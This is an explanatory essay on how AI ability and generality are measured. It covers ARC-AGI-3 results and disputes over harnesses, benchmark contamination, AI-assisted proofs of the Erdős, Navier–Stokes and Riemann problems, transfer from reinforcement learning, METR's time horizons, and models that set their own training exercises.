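Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model at launch, with 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. Coding agents did the first analysis and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was learning what a button did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In cd82, Opus had found how to turn the container by its fourth move and had observed the paint by its sixth. It never connected either with the target, and it scored zero.

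The models also mistook the games for others that they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and cd82 as a sand simulation. Although the designers had tried to leave nothing recognisable, slight resemblances misled the models, which wasted moves testing the rules of the wrong game.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus wrongly concluded that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but the first level could be won despite this mistake, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

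ARC Prize thinks the two models had different weaknesses. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't stick to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Poor reasoning may not have been the cause, because OpenAI later found that the test software was discarding its models' reasoning after every move.

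*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, limits scores, since a language model receives 4,096 numbers where a person sees a picture. ARC Prize had already rejected this kind of explanation because the same models solved some games in the same format with the right harness. However, one such harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may have made up for poor perception.

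### From half a per cent to nearly all

Scores rose quickly from July 2026. The table shows results in ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and in a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own features for managing context.

| Result published | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none reported |
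| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation announced on 4 December. The winners' press release confirms the report's competition results, but not its scores for the commercial models.

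Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise comes from training on similar games. The Decoder wrote in July that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's leap, that targeted training was a plausible factor, and that independent tests suggested smaller gains. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared for its games, but it can't inspect the training of commercial models, which it accesses over the internet. The private games protect against memorised solutions, but less so against practice on thousands of invented games of the same kind. ARC Prize suspects that this kind of practice happened with the puzzles.

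### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to reflect the model with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible. The model got a short prompt telling it to win and the text of its own earlier replies, but no tools. The foundation argued that a future AGI would not need task-specific outside help, and that a score achieved with a clever harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

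Evidence for this came from before the launch, when researchers designed harnesses using three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

Later harnesses succeeded on nearly all the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models' weights did not change. ARC Prize has not verified the 99 per cent score, and anyone can study the public games. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with another model and kept the better result.

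OpenAI raised a different objection in July 2026, arguing that the official setup was itself a poor harness. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves also disappeared from it.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning in context from move to move, and the other compacted long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI did the testing itself, but neither setting contains information about the games.

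Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that companies will then use different settings, which he considers acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

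| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

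The scores at the "none" reasoning setting are the most informative about memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra barely needed to reason before each move, as long as it could build on earlier steps. With the Standard harness, it scored 34 points lower even at maximum effort. If "none" is an accurate label, there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the adapter's benefit must have come from how it kept the rest of the conversation. The usual explanation is instead that the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

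Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

To adapt to a new game, a player therefore has to discover the rules and then remember them for hundreds of moves. The Standard harness tests both abilities, along with skill at writing notes. Astra's notes were unusually good, but they still did not replace the full record. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, and one entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing and that the player was facing west.

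The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, since every company's model works under the same conditions. Live Science described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW pointed out that it uses documented features any programmer can call. Both descriptions make sense, because anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival needs an equivalent for its own.

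Neither harness carries Astra's discoveries from one game to the next. In its analysis of the earlier models, ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but this is a generous use of the term.

### Fewer moves and higher costs

Astra ran at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter in the comparison with people. It beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now says this holds only for brute-force methods, and that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

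The number of actions doesn't show whether people and models learn in the same way. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers recorded people thinking aloud while they played the public games, so that others can compare the players' guesses and changes of mind with those of models. The collection covers 144 successful games by 64 people. Their action counts can't be compared with the official baseline, because the researchers asked for detailed commentary rather than speed.

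Human testers cost far less than Astra, whose run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Because they were also paid for failed attempts, a completed game cost more than $12.78. The foundation also calculates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, but this excludes the cost of hiring the player.

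Cheaper systems are catching up. In the 2026 competition, the research group Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent on the other set of private games, according to Faisal. The rules allowed each entry only one graphics chip and nine hours. These entries are built specifically for the games, so they are poor evidence of general intelligence, but they show that this kind of adaptation need not cost hundreds of dollars per game.

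### Whether the goalposts have moved

According to the March paper, a system had to match human efficiency on private games it had never seen to beat ARC-AGI-3. Astra did this with the Provider Adapter. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model they had tested, but his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

According to ARC Prize, its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. A new manager, for example, finds that staff react differently to the same request, and gets no clear signal that the job is done. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts the games with an experiment in which AI agents spent six days on open-ended research projects. The agents wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing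 weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

This can look like moving the goalposts. Three times, ARC Prize has released a test that AI could not do, and each time AI has learned to do it without the foundation declaring AGI. The March paper also said that the official leaderboard should help the public to sense how close leading models were to human-level general intelligence. A score of 99.9 per cent ought then to mean that they are close, just as 0.5 per cent meant that they were a long way off.

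But the foundation's definition of AGI was the same in September as in March, and the March paper said the remaining gap between AI and people was a "moving target" that would require new versions. Failing a test can also be informative even if passing it proves little. Someone who fails a driving theory exam isn't ready to drive, but passing doesn't show that they are. Turing took the opposite view of his imitation game, which he thought showed a lot if a machine passed and little if it failed.

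The charge is therefore mostly unfair so far. It would be easier to dismiss if ARC Prize had said what result would persuade it. Because its definition covers every skill that people can learn, success on a finite set of games cannot show that a system meets it.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, could strengthen the critics' case. ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and, according to Faisal, is aiming it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Until now, the foundation has insisted that untrained members of the public can solve every task. If they can also solve the new tasks, ARC-AGI-4 will measure another ability that people have and models may lack. But if only exceptional people can solve them, a model could fail the test and still be as intelligent as most of the people who set the earlier baselines.

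## Generalising beyond the training data

The ARC Prize Foundation can keep its games private. Most other questions people ask a language model resemble something on the internet, and the leading companies don't publish what they train on. When a model answers such a question correctly, people outside the company can't easily tell how much it relied on similar material in its training data.

### Three ways to reach the same answer

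*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses an old puzzle about whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed.

Suppose three solvers are asked whether dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard that is missing two squares of the same colour. The first remembers reading that the answer is no. The second guesses no because a similar puzzle had that answer. The third notices that every domino covers one black and one white square, while this board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. All three give the right answer, but only the third has a rule that also works for a board with a thousand squares on each side. A computer that tries every arrangement of dominoes would get the answer too, but it would have to start again for the larger board.

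Roitblat argues that success on a test doesn't show how the solver reached the answer. A solver that understood the colour rule would answer correctly, but it is a fallacy to infer from a correct answer that the solver understood the rule.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers can search the data for the exact wording of test questions, but this misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests.

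One way to control for memorisation is to change a known problem so that the rule stays the same but the answer differs. A model that relies on the memorised answer will then fail, though one trained on many close variants may still pass.

Another way to test generalisation is to use problems written after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, a programming test from 2024, records when each of its contest problems was published. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems published after September 2023, when the models were released, which suggests that their training data included some of the older ones. But new problems can closely resemble old ones. When small models did surprisingly well on an American mathematics competition in February 2025, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found close matches for some of its questions on websites from years earlier.

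The strictest way to rule out memorisation is to test a model on a problem that nobody has solved, but a problem thought to be unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which is useful but shows an ability to search the literature rather than to solve new problems.

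### Two older failures

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often learn a fact in one direction only. The researchers fine-tuned models on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. The internet has many more pages about Cruise than about his mother, so the training data gave the fact mostly in one order.

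The failure affects facts stored in the weights. Models easily reverse the sentence about Hawthorne if it is in the context window. In a 2025 experiment with invented facts, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this difference and found that fine-tuning worked much better if a model first wrote out the implications of each fact and then trained on those as well. The notes in SEAL probably help for the same reason. A reasoning model can sometimes get round the problem by thinking of candidates and checking each in the direction it knows. Newer models identify Pfeiffer's son, but so many articles have used the example since 2023 that these models' answers are almost no evidence of whether the underlying weakness has gone.

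*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested whether language models could solve school maths problems after the names and numbers were changed. The researchers turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The new versions required the same reasoning as the originals, but most of the models scored lower on them, some by several percentage points.

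A second change lowered scores far more. The researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, perhaps because numbers in school problems usually have to be used. GPT-4o's score fell from about 95 per cent to 63, and the score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from about 95 to 77.

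The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning. That conclusion was too strong, at least for the best models. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when only names and numbers changed. Desi Ivanova and colleagues later pointed out that many of the smaller drops could be due to chance, and that the new versions of the problems tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Irrelevant details mislead people too, and the study had no human comparison.

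School mathematics problems no longer distinguish between the leading models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an introduction to its collection of open problems, reports that high-school mathematics was still difficult for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant for only the best human experts. A misleading remark might still cause a current model to fail, but the 2024 scores can't be used to describe current models.

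### Answers that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a respected test that has been affected by contamination. For over a year, companies quoted their scores on it at almost every model launch. It contains 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model has to write a fix for each that passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are also on the internet.

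OpenAI published an audit on 23 February 2026 and stopped using the test. The audit found that leading models, including OpenAI's own, had been trained on some of the problems and could reproduce the human-written fix for certain ones. A rising score therefore partly reflected how much of the test a model had been trained on.

The audit also found errors that made scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and at least 59.4 per cent (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test) had checks that rejected correct repairs. A programmer who had never seen the original repairs would fail some of these problems despite writing a correct repair, whereas a model that remembered the originals would pass. Near the top of the scale, the test could therefore reward memory more than programming skill.

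OpenAI did not calculate how many points contamination had added to the models' scores, and nobody else can do so without the training data. The audit also does not show that the models couldn't program.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

Erdős left hundreds of problems, many easy to state but very hard to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used them to test AI systems under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems had already solved several Erdős problems, but nobody had used the problems to measure ability rigorously.

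Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, including GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. Astra scored 3 per cent, or two problems out of 68.

Solving two problems is a better result than it may sound, because specialists had left both unanswered and recall is a very unlikely explanation. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October, but the training data of every model tested so far ended before the first of these solutions. Unlike most announcements of AI discoveries, the test also records failures, so it can show how often a system succeeds.

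### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the start of six extraordinary months.

In September OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes OpenAI's result as a "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The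 institute's official problem statement includes a version with such a force, so a forced breakdown could qualify for the prize.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs that related fluid equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on forced breakdowns for years. On 20 November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Understanding AI writes that OpenAI solved the Millennium problem, but Hindustan Times still counted only the Poincaré conjecture, of the seven problems, as solved.

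On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming them could take some time. Until they are confirmed, the results with Lean proofs are much stronger evidence than the total number of results.

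### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If Riemann was right, the error for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million. His exact conjecture is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line.

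Anthropic had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis in August. Claude didn't prove it, but produced a partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of one agent's part in the work. Another copy of Claude had told the agent to develop a particular idea. In three and a half hours, without using the internet, the agent found that the idea didn't work and reached a result using an approach its instructions hadn't suggested. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it shows what the agent tried but not everything it considered.

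On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, written with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean. A program can check such a proof, but people still have to confirm that it checked the right thing. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports four checks.

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Lean's standard mathematical library.
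2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the library's statement, so he had not proved something easier under the same name.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

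The communities certified both the statement and the proof, and said they had "full confidence" in it. For an error to remain, all these programs would have to have missed it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and won't consider a prize until at least two years after publication.

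Who did what is less certain, because the account comes mainly from Alpöge. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, says it "far outpaced me" near the end, and says he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used.

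Nobody had read the whole proof by the start of December. Alpöge claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines of code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran their own checks on the new code, with favourable results. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all of this code, while people mostly gave directions and advice.

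### How far the proof counts as generalisation

A model's training data can't have included a proof that didn't exist. An independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had shown colleagues a long draft proof of his own months earlier, but he had not published it, and it takes a completely different approach.

It is harder to say how much of the proof consists of known pieces. An analysis that ITHome describes found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest builds the tools it requires, including much established mathematics that nobody had written in Lean before. Stepanov's method was also well known, but mathematicians had had it for over fifty years without finding this proof, and adapting a method to a setting where its main step fails takes more than matching a new problem to an old one. Rubinstein's 15-step explanation, summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz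 Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way, and human mathematicians get credit for such connections.

The proof also counts against Roitblat's 2025 prediction that the models of the time could report insights people had already had, but could not solve a problem that required a new one. He could reply that Alpöge supplied the insight. That would be fair for the basic strategy, but it doesn't fit Alpöge's account of the final stage of the work or the agent that abandoned its instructions in August.

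A long list of AI proofs could overstate how well AI systems generalise if they succeed only on famous problems that happen to suit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That covers a large class of tasks, but excludes the many whose results can't be definitely tested.

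### Uneven ability

Understanding AI suggests that models may come to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. In *AI #196*, published on 26 November, Mowshowitz (2026) listed "breakthroughs everywhere" among the uses of AI and, a few lines later, wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. This is one commentator's judgement, but someone so impressed by the proofs has no obvious reason to belittle the models.

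Hardly anyone combines these strengths and weaknesses. Someone who can prove a famous theorem can nearly always plan a party adequately, so people assume, from their experience with each other, that a machine with the first ability also has the second.

Dhar and colleagues propose a measure of such unevenness. They order tasks by difficulty and plot how often a model succeeds at each level. Suppose two models each complete half of all tasks. One completes every task in the easier half and none in the harder half, while the other completes some tasks and fails others at every level. Their averages are the same, but the first model is more predictable, and it scores as more general on this measure because its successes cover a narrower range of difficulty. The measure only makes sense for models with similar averages, since a model that can do only the very easiest tasks also has a narrow range.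 It also depends on whose difficulty one uses, since proving a theorem is harder than planning a wedding for nearly everyone, but perhaps not for Claude.

### What reinforcement learning carries over

The unevenness may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can for mathematics and code. Planning a wedding has no such check, and Roitblat would call it an ill-structured problem, one with no fixed set of moves and no definite test of success. He gives the harder example of protecting Venice from the sea, where people first have to decide whether to build barriers, raise the city or cut carbon emissions.

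So much depends on whether training in mathematics improves a model at other things. In July 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways, and the effect on other subjects depended on the method. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance in those subjects, whereas imitating worked solutions often made it worse.

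Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models in six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training came from a different field. Improvement at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables mostly required training in the same field. The first three fields are common in pre-training text and the others are rarer, so reinforcement learning may have brought out knowledge the models already had.

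Yang Yue and colleagues made a stronger case for this in April 2025. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the original model has a probability *p* = 0.005 of solving a problem on each attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. Training that raises *p* to 0.6 makes the model far more useful without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with a single attempt, while the original models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. Training had made good answers more likely and narrowed the range of approaches the models used.

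Researchers at Nvidia replied within weeks. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The narrowing may therefore result from short training on few kinds of problem. All these experiments used open models much smaller than Astra or Claude, and nearly all their tests had answers that a program could check. They show some transfer from mathematics to other subjects with checkable answers. There is much less evidence either way for writing, management or open-ended research, because work that can't be checked automatically is hard to train models on and hard to test them on. The six-day research trials that Buntz describes are an exception, and the agents did badly in them.

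### Words heard by a child

Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. American children hear an estimated two to seven million words a year, so a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than about 100 million. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much text they train on.

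The comparison with children exaggerates the difference, because the model also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on 100 million words or fewer. The best entry in 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words when tested mostly on grammar and simple understanding. A network can therefore learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though that entry went through its text many times.

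Children also see, hear and touch things, and Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its training text. But children who are born blind learn to speak fluently, so language models' lack of visual data can't explain most of the difference.

The most common reply is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. Hundreds of millions of years of trial and error shaped the brain, and a fair comparison would include them. On this view, pre-training does for a model what evolution did for the child, and only what the model learns afterwards should count as its own learning.

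This has some merit, but evolution can't have passed on very much detail. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. A genome can specify how a brain grows and what it finds easy to learn, but it doesn't encode English words or knowledge of chemistry.

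Learning efficiency is decisive in both Chollet's definition of intelligence and ARC Prize's definition of AGI, though ARC Prize's game scores capture only part of it. Treating pre-training as a model's "evolution" doesn't make the model more intelligent under Chollet's definition, because his formula counts priors as well as experience. Legg and Hutter's formula favours quick learners but does not penalise a system for what it learned beforehand. Under the definitions from Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues and OpenAI's Charter, a model that needed 12 trillion words to learn something is no worse than one that needed 100 million.

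## How far models direct their own learning

People at Meta chose Llama 3's training text, decided how to train the model and judged when it was good enough to release. Most adults, by contrast, can work out for themselves what they need to know for a new job. Several definitions of AGI require autonomy, which seems to include this ability. But autonomy covers two abilities, and most measurements concern only one.

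### Stamina and self-direction

Stamina, the ability to work for a long time without help, is different from self-direction, the ability to decide what to learn, find the material and judge the result. A night watchman shows stamina when he works for eight hours without speaking to anybody, but his employer decides what he guards. A doctoral student who needs help every day can still direct her own learning by choosing her subject, finding the relevant papers and deciding which results to trust.

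OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems but doesn't specify whether that means stamina or self-direction. Most valuable work takes stamina, and some of it, such as research, also takes self-direction. Morris and colleagues base their levels of autonomy on how much people leave to the system, which could involve either ability. Will Conner clearly meant self-direction when he demanded, on Daily Nous, a system that forms new goals.

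### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of models' ability to complete long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

METR first times people with the relevant expertise. It then runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is

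P(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures fix *k* at about 0.58. The curve predicts that the model completes 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks. For 99 per cent reliability, it gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That result is too far from the measurements to take literally, but anyone who needs work to be right nearly every time should not plan around the five-hour figure.

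The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model runs. An agent might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, or work all night on a half-hour task and fail. The original tasks all involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI abilities differ greatly between types of task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR does not seem to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

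Longer tasks would fix this problem, but they would still measure how long a task a model can complete. METR supplies every task and decides what counts as success, so a model could reach a time horizon of a month without ever choosing what to work on.

### Who does what when a model improves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a developer divides this work between people and agents. The table combines that description with the usual practice in training.

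| Step | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing what the next model should do better | People, who still set OpenAI's research priorities |
| Building datasets and practice environments | Engineers, with agents writing more and more of the code |
| Writing the rewards | People decide what to reward, though a program or another model often gives the score |
| Running the training | Engineers, with agents that monitor runs and trace faults |
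| Judging the results | Automatic tests, and people who decide which ideas and results to pursue |
| Deciding to retrain, release or stop | People |

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. OpenAI also states directly that people set the priorities. This is better evidence of who directs the work than planning's small share of output, because the decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines.

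### Models that set their own exercises

In research projects, models have taken over some of these steps. Voyager, a 2023 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used GPT-4 to play the video game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the character already had, such as making a stone pickaxe once it had a wooden one. It wrote a program to carry out the task, and a separate call to GPT-4 checked the result. Voyager saved successful programs in a library for later use. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choices with a random order of tasks, the agent discovered 93 per cent fewer items.

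Voyager is a fairly good example of autonomous learning because it sought, selected and retained its own skills, without any change to the weights. But the researchers had told it to discover as many different things as possible, and GPT-4, the model it used, had already learned a lot about *Minecraft* in training, including that players collect wood before stone.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that trains its weights on exercises of its own. The model writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for setting an exercise is

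1 − *s* if *s* is above zero, and 0 if *s* is zero.

An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight gets 0.125. Exercises that it always or never solves get nothing. The reward is highest for difficult exercises that the model can still solve. One model with seven billion weights improved by about ten percentage points on average in tests of programming and mathematics, although people wrote none of its exercises.

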